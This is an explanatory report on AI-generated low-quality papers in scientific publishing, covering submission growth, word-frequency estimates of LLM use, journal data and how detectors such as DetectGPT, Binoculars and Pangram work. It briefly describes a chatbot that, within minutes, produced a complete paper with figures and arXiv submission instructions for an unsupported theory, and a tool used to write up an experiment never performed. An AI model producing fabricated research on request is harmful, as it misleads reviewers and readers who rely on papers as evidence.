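# Detecting and filtering AI-generated slop in scientific publishing

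## What is AI slop in science, and why do editors want to filter it?

AI slop is low-effort, high-volume AI output that looks finished but has little substance. In scientific publishing, it takes the form of manuscripts that have the usual parts of a paper, such as an abstract, figures and a reference list, but little or no sound research. The usual source is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next. Journals, conferences and preprint servers (websites such as arXiv that post papers before peer review) depend on people to read submissions, and they now receive more than those people can check. arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025, according to Singh (2025).

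In October 2026, *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presented a slop detector that looks for broken reasoning across a whole paper instead of machine-like wording. In late November, *热点回应丨论文AI检测亟待划定边界* (何, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, described a proposal to analyse a text's rhetorical structure and sort papers into four classes: AI-generated, disguised to evade detection, AI-polished and human.

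Anna Wexler, a journal editor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Marketplace that it was "a little bit depressing and disheartening" to see colleagues submit articles written with AI (*AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself*, 2026). In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) found signs that AI-generated text is increasingly clogging philosophy's preprint servers.

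### From submission to publication

In physics, mathematics and computer science, a paper often goes to a preprint server first. At arXiv, a volunteer moderator gives it what the site's founder, Paul Ginsparg, described to Singh as a "one look approximation to peer review". The moderator, who might skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, looks for signs that the author does not know the field's literature and methods. A typical example is a paper announcing that Einstein was wrong. Most submissions that pass this check go online, though nobody at this stage has tested whether the results are right.

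The author then sends the paper to a journal or conference, where an editor or organiser may reject it without sending it to reviewers. This is called a desk rejection, and the practice is much older than LLMs. Allesina (2009), in *Accelerating the pace of discovery by changing the peer review algorithm*, noted that top journals were already rejecting a considerable fraction of manuscripts this way, and possibly losing good ones.

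If the paper isn't rejected at this stage, the editor looks for reviewers. These are researchers in the same field, usually unpaid, who read the paper closely and write a report on it. Roy Perlis, editor in chief of the journal *JAMA+AI*, said in Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026) that reviewers have been harder to find since the pandemic because more researchers decline requests or don't answer. Those who accept get little credit for careful work, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) blames that for rushed reviews and declining quality.

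The editor weighs the reports and accepts the paper, asks for changes or rejects it. Rejection is seldom final, because the author can send the same manuscript to another journal, where a new editor and new reviewers start again. Allesina pointed out that a manuscript often goes through review several times before publication. Papers get less scrutiny after publication. BMJ (2026) described post-publication review as dependent on a relatively small number of specialised sleuths.

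Most of the unpaid hours therefore go into peer review, so a filter saves the most time if it works before that stage. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes what happens without one. Over two months, reputable journals sent Munger three papers to review that Munger judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. Munger wrote to the editors each time, and they declined to act, though they allowed that a critical review could mention the concern. Munger judged the papers by their prose and did not use a test, so the three cases are better evidence of how editors respond than of how common such papers are.

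### Polishing, drafting and producing a whole paper

Researchers use LLMs in very different ways, the lightest of which is correcting the grammar or smoothing the English in text the author has already written. In a *Nature* survey of 5,000 academics that Undark cites, 28 percent reported using AI to edit their papers. Perlis called the tools "a game changer" for some authors, and people who write in a second language stand to gain the most.

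Drafting goes further, as an author might hand over notes and results and ask for an introduction or a discussion section. About 8 percent of the academics in the same survey said they had used AI to write a first draft, translate a paper or summarise other articles for use in their own, though some people may not admit to it. An LLM that drafts can supply content as well as wording, such as what earlier work found or why a result matters. In *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, a Chinese science-news report (王, 2026), Lena Holzwarth of the University of Tübingen warned that working ideas out in writing is part of doing research, and that authors who leave all the writing to a model give that part up. Singh accepts using a model to clean up prose, but not to invent steps in the argument that the author cannot defend.

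A paper is AI-assisted if its authors did the research and used an LLM to edit, translate or draft some of the text. It is AI-generated if an AI system produced most or all of the text, and often the research as well. According to Scientific American, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and colleagues used one such system, the AI Scientist, to produce a paper without human involvement. Another system, FARS, starts from a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript. Oh and colleagues used its papers as test material. FARS papers come with result files that a reader could inspect, but the term "AI-generated" also covers a manuscript that someone requested from a chatbot without any experiment behind it.

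Editors cannot reliably tell from wording alone which of these they have received. Andrew Gray of University College London told 王 that current detection tools cannot distinguish text an LLM wrote entirely from text it only polished, because both have similar features. Journals that want to remove poor AI-generated papers therefore risk also removing papers that an LLM only polished.

### Which of these papers are slop?

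*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) adopts the Oxford Dictionary's definition of slop as material that an LLM produced and that people often view as low-quality, inaccurate or unwanted. The study acknowledges that "low-quality" and "unwanted" are hard to measure and that human writing can also read as slop. In its summary of the scholarship, *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) lists low informational usefulness, questionable quality and formulaic style as slop's recurring features, and reports that people's judgements of slop are not a simple yes or no.

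Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, do not expect a sharp boundary either. They describe typical slop by three features that most examples share:

- superficial competence: the output shows skill that would take real expertise without AI, but substance, craft or the intention to communicate is missing underneath;
- asymmetric effort: making it takes far less work than it would have taken without AI;
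- mass producibility: anyone can make it in quantity and spread it through digital channels.

Kommers and colleagues partly defend slop, arguing that it meets real demand and can carry meaning for the people who use it, as kitsch once did. A picture can please its audience without being true, but other people use a research paper as evidence, so this defense is much weaker for papers.

Superficial competence is the most useful of the three features for an editor, because the other two apply to almost anything an LLM writes. A polished report of a real study has substance, so it is not slop, even if its sentences sound machine-written. An AI-generated paper that took little effort to produce is not slop either, if its experiments took place and its conclusions follow from them.

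Raphael Wimmer, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Regensburg, used Prism to write up an experiment that Wimmer had never performed, which took 54 seconds. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* describes the tool as a free workspace for scientific writing with the GPT-5.2 model built in. "Clogging the scientific publishing pipeline has never been easier," Wimmer wrote on the social network Bluesky, according to a news report by Elizabeth Gibney quoted in *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), a blog post on scholarly publishing. The demonstration measured speed, not whether a journal would have accepted the result, and Wimmer, unlike many people who might try this, knows what a paper in the field should look like.

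Expertise may not be necessary, though. Ginsparg told Singh that during a hike, his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, and with no technical content from either of them, the chatbot produced an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting to arXiv.

Some papers with this kind of weakness get published. *Theoretical Physics Slop* discusses a published physics paper with an AI contribution that physicist Jonathan Oppenheim took a while to recognise as nonsense. He expects more papers to pass review because they "look technically correct".

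Oh and colleagues use a narrower term, "scientific slop", for recurring breaks in how a paper's sections, claims, citations and evidence connect. Ginsparg had told Singh a year earlier about a similar problem, in which papers make grand claims in the abstract and introduction and never return to them in the conclusion. Human-written papers can have such breaks too, so the term describes a fault in the reasoning and, unlike "AI slop", doesn't imply that AI wrote the paper.

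### Why checking costs more than writing

If three reviewers each spend three hours on a manuscript like Wimmer's, their combined nine hours is 600 times as long as the write-up took. The three hours are an assumption, but reviewing would still take longer than writing if the figure were much lower. If the reviewers reject the paper and the author sends it elsewhere, reviewers at the next journal spend those hours again.

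*Flooded Zones Part 1* compares AI slop in science to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker swamps a computer with requests. Such attacks work when using up the victim's resources takes less effort than supplying them. Scientific publishing used to have some protection because writing even a bad paper took far longer than reading one. Although the imbalance in effort is similar, the comparison is misleading about motives. Singh reports that the rise in arXiv submissions comes mainly from newcomers, some of whom act in good faith after a chatbot has over-encouraged them, while others are padding their CVs.

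LLMs have also made each check harder. Moderators and reviewers used to take clear, well-informed prose as a rough sign of competent work, which made the one-look check possible. Ginsparg now thinks that this signal "could be inverted", with fluency hiding a lack of substance, and says that AI slop often can't be recognized from the abstract or a skim of the full text. A moderator who wants to catch it has to follow the argument step by step, which is a reviewer's job and not one arXiv was set up to do.

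Fraudulent and nonsensical papers were being published long before LLMs. Paper mills are businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell authorship of them. Lagidze (2026), in *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research*, reports that the share of cancer papers with signs of paper-mill origin rose from about 1 percent in the early 2000s to nearly one in six by 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* counts more than 280 gibberish papers from SCIgen, a spoof program that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote nearly 20 years earlier. It also counts nearly 19,000 papers with at least five "tortured phrases", the odd substitutes for standard terms that clumsy paraphrasing leaves behind. American Scientist's *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop* (2026) traces the demand for such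 papers to a culture in which researchers must publish or perish. LLMs made these papers cheaper to produce and more fluent, so they need not contain the tortured phrases that a program can search for.

### How to read a detector's results

A detector typically gives each paper a score. People easily misread the score from a prose detector, a program that judges from the wording alone whether an LLM wrote a text. Yuan Junpeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences explained to 何 that the score is the probability that AI generated the text, so 40 percent does not mean that AI wrote 40 percent of it.

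Someone then has to choose the score at which the detector flags a paper. 何 reports that more than 100 Chinese universities now include detector scores in their checks on student theses, and that most set the warning line between 30 and 40 percent.

An invented example shows that the choice matters a good deal. A detector scores ten papers, one AI-generated and one human-written on each of five topics. A higher score means the paper looks more AI-generated.

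| Topic | AI-generated paper | Human-written paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

At a threshold of 0.25, the detector flags all five AI-generated papers, so its true-positive rate (the share of AI-generated papers it flags) is 100 percent. It also flags two of the five human-written papers, so its false-positive rate (the share of human-written papers it flags) is 40 percent. At a threshold of 0.65, it flags no human-written papers but only three of the five AI-generated ones, which lowers its true-positive rate to 60 percent.

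Two other measures need no threshold. Pairwise accuracy is how often a detector, given an AI paper and a human paper on the same topic, ranks the AI paper as more AI-like. Here it does so on four of five topics, or 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares every AI-generated paper with every human-written one, regardless of topic. The AI-generated paper scores higher in 22 of the 25 comparisons, for an AUROC of 0.88. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. In both measures, a tie counts as half a point.

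Editors, however, receive manuscripts one at a time rather than in pairs, and must decide whether each manuscript's score is high enough to act on. Oh and colleagues therefore also report the true-positive rate at a 5 percent false-positive rate, which is the share of AI-generated papers a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 5 of every 100 human-written papers. A detector can rank pairs well and still do badly on this measure if many AI-generated papers score only a little higher than their human counterparts.

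All of these figures measure how well detectors identify whether a paper is AI-generated. A detector therefore counts as correct when it flags a sound AI-generated paper or passes a worthless human-written one.

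## How much AI-written material is reaching journals and preprint servers?

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gave these figures on arXiv's blog and added that the last month's papers had generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five papers. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Most of the second came in its final year, because the total in September 2025 was still only about 26,000. October 2026 brought another record of 42,152, despite a new cap on submissions per author, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

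Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools, which make some aspects of research faster, and reports that repositories are receiving more submissions per author. A year earlier, Singh found that newcomers accounted for most of the rise. Both may be true, and the monthly totals can't show how much each contributed. Growth also varied by field. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, notes that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026. Some of that growth surely comes from more people working on AI, whether or not they use it to write.

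Journals have published much less about their own submissions. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) say they believe their journal, *Organization Science*, is the first to report how AI has affected its review process. The journal received 42 percent more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. ChatGPT was already available during the second half of the earlier period, so the figure may understate the increase since its release. Submissions rose by 20 percent during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gartenberg and colleagues also cite NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where submissions grew by 75 percent between 2023 and 2025.

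### Estimating LLM use from word counts

Submission totals don't show whether authors used LLMs, so researchers estimate this by counting words that LLMs favour and that fit almost any topic, such as "delve", "pivotal" and "underscore". *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) reports that "underscore" appeared in about 3 percent of full texts from 2022 and nearly 30 percent from 2025 in PubMed Central, the US National Institutes of Health's archive of biomedical papers. People used the word before ChatGPT, so a single use doesn't prove that an LLM wrote the paper, but a tenfold rise across the archive in three years is hard to attribute to a change in human taste.

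The difficult part is turning such a rise into a share of papers. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, did it in four steps:

1. They started from 379 marker words whose use in biomedical abstracts had jumped in 2024. Some are rare, like "delves", and some are ordinary, like "these" and "potential".
2. For each month or year, they counted the share of papers containing at least one word from a chosen list of markers. Call this share *q*.
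3. They fitted a straight line to the same share in 2018–2022 and extended it to 2023–2025. The line gives *p*, the share of papers that would have contained a marker if nobody had used an LLM.
4. They converted the difference between *q* and *p* into the share of papers that an LLM had helped to write.

Without the last step, the estimate would leave out LLM-edited papers that would have contained a marker word anyway. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 percent of papers would contain a marker word without LLMs, and that LLM editing always leaves one. If 75 out of 100 papers are LLM-edited, all 75 contain a marker word, and so do 15 of the other 25, for a total of 90. Without LLMs, the total would have been 60. The difference is only 30, so it misses 45 of the 75 LLM-edited papers.

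In general, if *β* is the share of papers with LLM help and *m* is the share of those papers that contain a marker, then

*q* = (1 − *β*)*p* + *βm*, and therefore *β* = (*q* − *p*) / (*m* − *p*).

Nobody can observe *m* directly, but it can't be larger than 1, so *β* must be at least (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*). In the example, this minimum is 30/40, or 75 percent. The real word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33 percent, which gives a minimum of 17/67, or about 25 percent.

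One word gives a weak minimum because many LLM-edited abstracts don't contain it. A list of words does better if it is the right length. The 200 rarest markers gave a minimum of only 11 percent for the same month because many LLM-edited abstracts contain none of them. If the list includes too many common words, nearly every human-written paper contains one, so 1 − *p* shrinks towards zero and the result becomes unstable. Holzwarth and colleagues tried lists of many lengths, discarded those with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and kept the one with the highest minimum. With that list, *q* was usually close to 1, which suggests that *m* was too, so they treat the result as an estimate of actual use.

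They tested the procedure on simulated texts in which they had set the share of LLM use, and recovered that share to within 2 percentage points in every case. The simulation used known human word rates, so it confirmed the arithmetic but could not test whether a straight line drawn through 2018–2022 still describes human writing in 2025.

### LLM traces in biomedical papers

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1,194,287 English-language papers in PubMed Central that were published between 2017 and 2025 and divided into an introduction, methods, results and discussion. They estimate that 19 percent of full papers from 2023 had LLM help, 52 percent from 2024 and 77 percent from 2025. For December 2025 alone, the estimate was 89 percent, with a standard error of 3 points. A paper counts towards these figures if LLM vocabulary appears in any part of the text, so one polished section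 can be enough.

An LLM is more likely to leave a marker in a longer section, and authors have more text to edit there. To compare sections fairly, the team repeated the analysis on random 255-word passages, about the length of an abstract.

| Part of the paper, December 2025 | Whole part: LLM traces | 255-word passage: LLM traces |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
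| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| All four main sections together | 89% | 40% |

A passage from a discussion section was about twice as likely to show signs of LLM use as one from a methods section. The large drop for methods, from 54 to 32 percent, suggests that authors used LLMs on only parts of that section. Dmitry Kobak, one of the researchers, told 王 that the figures for results sections were a reason for caution because LLMs can make up data. Kobak also worried that LLM-written introductions could distort the prevailing view of a field.

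Differences between countries were even larger. In 2025 the estimate was 85 percent for papers whose first author worked in South Korea, 82 percent for China and 28 percent for the United Kingdom. It was 37 percent for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72 percent for the rest of the world, which fits with authors using LLMs to translate and polish. The low estimates are less certain than the high ones. In the English-speaking group, 92 percent of papers already contained a marker from the list in 2022, leaving little room for an increase, and the standard error for Canada was 14 percentage points.

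### Why the estimate for 2024 more than doubled

A year earlier, Kobak and other colleagues had estimated that LLMs helped with at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, the larger index of biomedical literature. The new method gives 31 percent for abstracts from that year. Kobak told 王 that the team at first suspected a mistake in its calculations.

Most of the change comes from the formula. The earlier study reported the simple difference, *q* − *p*, as a minimum, which would be 30 in the invented example, while the new one tries to estimate the true value, which would be 75. Differences between the samples may also explain a little of the gap, because the PubMed Central sample contains only open-access articles with the four standard sections. The 2024 figure rises from 31 percent for abstracts to 52 percent when the full text is included, since an author who wrote the abstract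 unaided may have used AI in other sections.

Surveys give some independent support. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70 percent of respondents said they used LLMs to help them write. Only a few hundred people responded, and not all were biomedical researchers, but Holzwarth and colleagues point out that people tend to under-report such use.

### Longer papers and fading words

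A study of astronomy papers gives a reason to be careful with the 89 percent figure. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, ran the same type of calculation on full texts, but with ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "observed", that LLMs would not be expected to overuse. The result should have been zero, but it was 51 percent.

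The cause was paper length. A longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once, and the median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025. The formula can greatly magnify this effect. If 98 percent of papers would have contained a word from the list and greater length raises that to 99 percent, the formula gives an apparent LLM share of 50 percent. Kousha and Thelwall had noticed a milder form of the problem in 2025, when they found "underscore" in 44 percent of review articles but only 28 percent of case reports, which are usually much shorter.

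It is unclear whether biomedical papers have grown longer by enough to distort the PubMed Central result. The 255-word passages avoid this problem because their length hardly varies, and abstracts mostly avoid it for the same reason. The estimate that about two-thirds of abstracts had LLM traces by the end of 2025 is therefore safer to rely on than the estimate of 89 percent for full papers.

Saad and Ting used a different estimate, based on how often marker words occur relative to a paper's length. They took the human rate from papers submitted before 2020 and the LLM-assisted rate from 392 papers whose authors said they had used a model. Across 207,111 papers, they estimated an LLM-assisted share of 20 percent in 2024, 54 percent in 2025 and 87 percent in the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure has a statistical margin of 8 points either way. It would be up to 26 points higher if human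 use of the marker words had stopped rising in 2020, and none of the variants they tried brought it below 36 percent. Estimated use is therefore still very widespread when the method accounts for length, though it reaches the biomedical level about half a year later.

Marker words also become less useful as authors learn to avoid them. In 2023, LLM-assisted astronomy papers used the markers 3.5 times as often as human-written ones would have, and by 2026 only 1.5 times as often. Use of "delve" has fallen since mid-2024, once it became notorious, while use of "underscore" was still rising in 2026. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found the same mixture in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI, with some terms declining between 2024 and 2025 and others still increasing. A fixed word list will miss more LLM use each year.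 It may also mistake human writing for LLM use, because people who read a lot of LLM prose may start to write like it. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger.

Authors' own statements can't replace these estimates. Only 0.81 percent of astronomy papers from 2025 mention using an LLM, or about one for every 66 papers that show a trace of LLM use. Almost all of these disclosures describe help with grammar, clarity or editing. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge LLM use. That share is far higher than in astronomy but well below any recent estimate of use.

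### How 89 percent and 12 percent can both be right

Word counts describe a collection of papers and cannot identify which ones had LLM help. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She, a biologist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, used Pangram to check individual articles from 13 biomedical journals, leaving out the methods sections. Pangram, a prose detector that the American Association for Cancer Research has also used, scores a text in overlapping windows of several hundred words. Of the papers published in 2025, 12.4 percent had at least one window that Pangram classed as AI-written. Six of 5,077 appeared to be entirely AI-generated, and none of the six disclosed any use of AI.

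False alarms are unlikely to explain the 12.4 percent. Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If its false alarm rate were even 0.3 percent, it would have had only about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them. This check assumes that people still write as they did in 2021.

Richard She tested what Pangram might miss by removing sections from ten human-written papers and having chatbots write replacements. The detector caught every replacement by three leading models, but only seven of ten abstracts by ChatGPT 5.1, which had just come out. The test used only complete sections written by chatbots, which are easier to detect than a human paragraph in which an LLM has fixed a few sentences.

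That difference accounts for much of the gap between the two studies. Suppose an author writes a discussion and asks an LLM to correct the English, and the corrected text contains "underscore" and "notably". The paper adds to the PubMed Central estimate, but Pangram may well classify every window as human. If the author instead asks the LLM to write the limitations paragraph, the paper can count in both studies. Richard She also found more intermediate scores in 2025 than before, and suspects that authors had rewritten AI-generated text.

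Timing matters too, because 89 percent is the estimate for December 2025, whereas 12.4 percent covers the whole year, for which the PubMed Central figure is 77 percent. The journals also differ. The 13 in the Pangram study include *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, where AI-written passages were very rare, and most of the flagged papers came from high-volume journals. Yet the mixture of journals and countries cannot be the whole story, since a large gap remains within each country:

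| Country, papers from 2025 | LLM traces in the text, Holzwarth and colleagues | At least one AI-classed passage, She |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 85% | 32% |
| China | 82% | 26% |
| United States | 39% | 7.4% |

The countries rank in the same order in both studies, even though one used word counts and the other a trained detector. We would expect this if both methods were detecting real LLM use, with the word counts also picking up much lighter use. But Pangram misses some AI-written text, and the full-text word-count estimates may be too high, so the difference between the two percentages should not be treated as the amount of harmless polishing.

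Heavy use also seems to be concentrated in certain laboratories. Richard She took the six apparently AI-generated papers and looked up 18 other 2025 papers by their senior authors. Pangram classed only two of the 18 as fully human-written, three as mostly AI-generated and one as fully AI-generated.

### Do LLM users publish more, and are their papers worse?

Authors who adopted LLMs posted 36 percent more preprints than those who did not, across arXiv, bioRxiv and the social-science server SSRN. Gartenberg and colleagues take the figure from a 2025 study by Kusumegi and others, whose data end in June 2024, well before the steepest growth at arXiv. Researchers with more to write up may also be quicker to adopt a writing tool, which could explain some of the difference.

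Papers with AI-written prose account for the growth in submissions to *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues ran Pangram on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions received since January 2021. After ChatGPT's release, the number with little or no AI writing fell, while every category with more AI writing grew. Together, those categories made up for the decline and produced the 42 percent increase in submissions.

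They also tested whether pressure to publish was driving the growth. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their output in a fixed list of journals, which includes *Organization Science*. Some schools then published much more in those journals. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had similar publication records before 2005 but responded less to the ranking. After ChatGPT's release, the schools that had responded more to the ranking increased their submissions, including heavily AI-written ones, more than the matched schools did. The difference was in the same direction when the researchers left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. This measure of pressure is indirect, since schools don't publish their bonus and promotion rules, but the result suggests that LLMs add the most papers where schools most reward the number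 of papers published.

The journal editors' decisions are the most useful evidence on quality. The editors probably did not know which papers contained AI writing, because the team calculated the AI scores for its own analysis. Scores run from 0 percent for wholly human text to 100 percent for wholly AI-generated text.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT's release | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
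|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light AI use did not visibly hurt a paper's prospects, and the slightly better results in the second row may be due to chance. Above 30 percent, prospects were much worse. The prose was also harder to read, with longer words and more jargon, although it used less passive voice and hedged less. Readability explains only a small part of the rejections. The team controlled for readability, handling editor, date and whether all the authors worked outside English-speaking countries, and still found that a fully AI-generated abstract was associated with a desk-rejection rate about 19 percentage points higher than a fully human one.

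These results don't show that using an LLM made a given paper worse. When the team compared submissions with high and low AI scores from the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Authors who rely heavily on LLMs may have submitted weaker papers anyway, or too few authors may have submitted both kinds of paper for a real effect to show up. Either way, a high score was better evidence about who was submitting than about what the LLM had done to the manuscript. The data also come from a single management journal, and the pattern could differ in a field where a paper's argument depends less on its wording.

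### How many of the papers are slop?

Desk rejections at *Organization Science* show that AI writing is a poor measure of slop. Since ChatGPT's release, the journal has desk-rejected 2,240 of the papers in the table. More than half of them (1,204) were in the group with the least AI writing, so editors screening only for AI-written prose would have missed them. In the group with the most AI writing, 144 papers went out to reviewers and 15 were invited to revise. The number of desk rejections isn't a count of slop either, because editors also reject sound papers that don't suit the journal.

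The biomedical studies are also limited because most of their papers had already been through peer review. Editors at 13 well-known journals let through six apparently AI-generated papers among 5,077, but we can infer almost nothing from that about what they rejected. arXiv's totals include everything authors submit, but they don't measure quality.

The evidence on how much AI-written material reaches journals and preprint servers is mostly the impressions of people who read submissions. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, telescoper (2026), an editor at the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, does not object to competent scientists using LLMs to work faster. But the editor thinks "fools" can use them to produce plausible but flawed articles very quickly, and that such articles make up much of the increase in submissions at the journal. The post gives no numbers.

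Counting slop would require specialists to read a random sample of submissions and check whether the evidence supports the claims. Checking 400 papers from a single month at arXiv, with two readers per paper and three hours per reading, would take 2,400 hours and still leave a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

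## How do detectors recognise machine-written prose?

Prose detectors use one of two methods. Some run a text through a language model and measure how predictable the words are. Others are classifiers, programs that have learned from labelled examples to tell human texts from machine-written ones. The best-known predictability tests date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers now use them mostly as simple baselines that a new detector ought to beat. Pangram, which the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR have used, is a classifier.

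### How predictable is the text?

An LLM gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and tends to pick from the more likely ones. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), which proposes a way to estimate these probabilities when a company keeps them private, the model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11 after the word "President". A detector can calculate the same probabilities for each token in a finished text.

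Perplexity combines those probabilities into one number. Its logarithm is

log PPL = −(1/*L*) × Σ log *p*(*wᵢ*)

where *L* is the number of words and *p*(*wᵢ*) is the model's probability for word *i*, given everything before it. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model was choosing between at each step. Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The perplexity is 2.8. A less predictable sentence, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.01, has a perplexity of 11.2. LLM text usually has the lower perplexity, because people don't choose their words to suit a model.

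The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a cutoff, but it misclassifies some human and some AI text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, note that such methods fail on human documents in the LLM's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence, because the model predicts them well. An unusual prompt causes the opposite error. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) calls this the "capybara problem", after a prompt asking for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. Any text on that subject contains improbable words, whether a person or an LLM writes it. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave the LLM's answer a score of only 49.71 percent for being AI-generated.

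### DetectGPT

*DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a test that compares a text with altered versions of itself. It has three steps:

1. A language model makes many slightly reworded versions of the text.
2. The LLM suspected of writing the text calculates the log probability of the original and of each reworded version.
3. The detector subtracts the average for the reworded versions from the figure for the original.

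As a formula, with *x* for the original and *x̃* for a reworded version:

*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average of log *p*(*x̃*)

If the LLM wrote the text, its words are already probable, so most changes make the text less probable and *d* is positive. In a human text, a change is about as likely to raise the probability as to lower it, so *d* is close to zero. For example, if a machine-written passage has a log probability of −40 and three reworded versions have −45, −46 and −47, *d* is 6. If a human passage has −60 and its reworded versions have −59, −61 and −61.5, *d* is 0.5. This quantity is called probability curvature because machine text tends to sit near a peak, where the log probability curves downwards on every side.

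On machine-generated news articles, DetectGPT improved on the best earlier method of this type by more than 0.1 AUROC for several LLMs. But it was designed for users with access to the LLM that wrote the text, and an editor doesn't know which LLM that was. It is also slow because it needs many reworded versions of each text. Emi and Spero made 100 per text when they compared DetectGPT with Pangram. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids most of that work by comparing each word with the alternatives the model could have produced at the same point.

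### Binoculars

Binoculars deals with the capybara problem by taking into account how predictable a text on the same subject could be. It uses two LLMs and divides the log perplexity under the first by a quantity called the log cross-perplexity. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), which used Binoculars to look for AI text in the encyclopaedia, writes the score of a text *s* as

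*B*(*s*) = log PPL₁(*s*) / log X-PPL₁,₂(*s*)

The denominator is

log X-PPL₁,₂(*s*) = −(1/*L*) × Σᵢ Σᵥ *p*₁(*v*) log *p*₂(*v*)

At each position *i*, the inner sum runs over every word *v* that could come next, with *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two models' probabilities for it. The top of the fraction measures how improbable the author's words are. The bottom measures how improbable the first model's predictions are, on average, according to the second model. An unusual subject raises both, so much of its effect cancels out. A low score suggests that an LLM wrote the text.

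These invented figures show the difference it makes:

| Text | log PPL | log X-PPL | Binoculars score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated, ordinary subject | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| AI-generated, capybara astrophysicist | 2.7 | 3.4 | 0.79 |
| Human-written, ordinary subject | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.04 |

With perplexity alone, any cutoff high enough to catch the capybara text would also flag the human text. A Binoculars threshold of 0.9 separates them. In practice, users set the threshold according to the false-positive rate they will accept. Binoculars is more practical than DetectGPT for an editor because neither of its two models has to be the one that wrote the text.

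*SPADE* (2026), a November paper on a new detector, still uses Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT for comparison, in some cases running them with newer LLMs. Oh and colleagues also used Binoculars as a baseline for their whole-paper detector. Emi and Spero argue that probability methods become weaker as LLMs improve. They report that the commercial detectors GPTZero and Originality.ai failed badly on text from GPT-4, though this evidence dates from 2024 and came from a competitor. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested all three commercial detectors in June 2026, GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across a text. GPTZero did almost as well as Pangram in that test, so predictability still appears to be useful, at least as part of a larger system.

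### How Pangram learns from pairs of texts

*How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026), the company's account of its detector, describes AI detection as identifying an author. An LLM acquires writing habits in training, and a classifier can learn to recognise them from enough examples without anyone listing them.

Emi and Spero, who founded Pangram, started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, including 3 million scientific papers. They set aside 4 million of the documents for testing. The classifier also needed carefully chosen AI-generated examples. If all the human texts were long biomedical papers and all the AI texts were short essays about recycling, a classifier could label every text correctly by subject or length alone.

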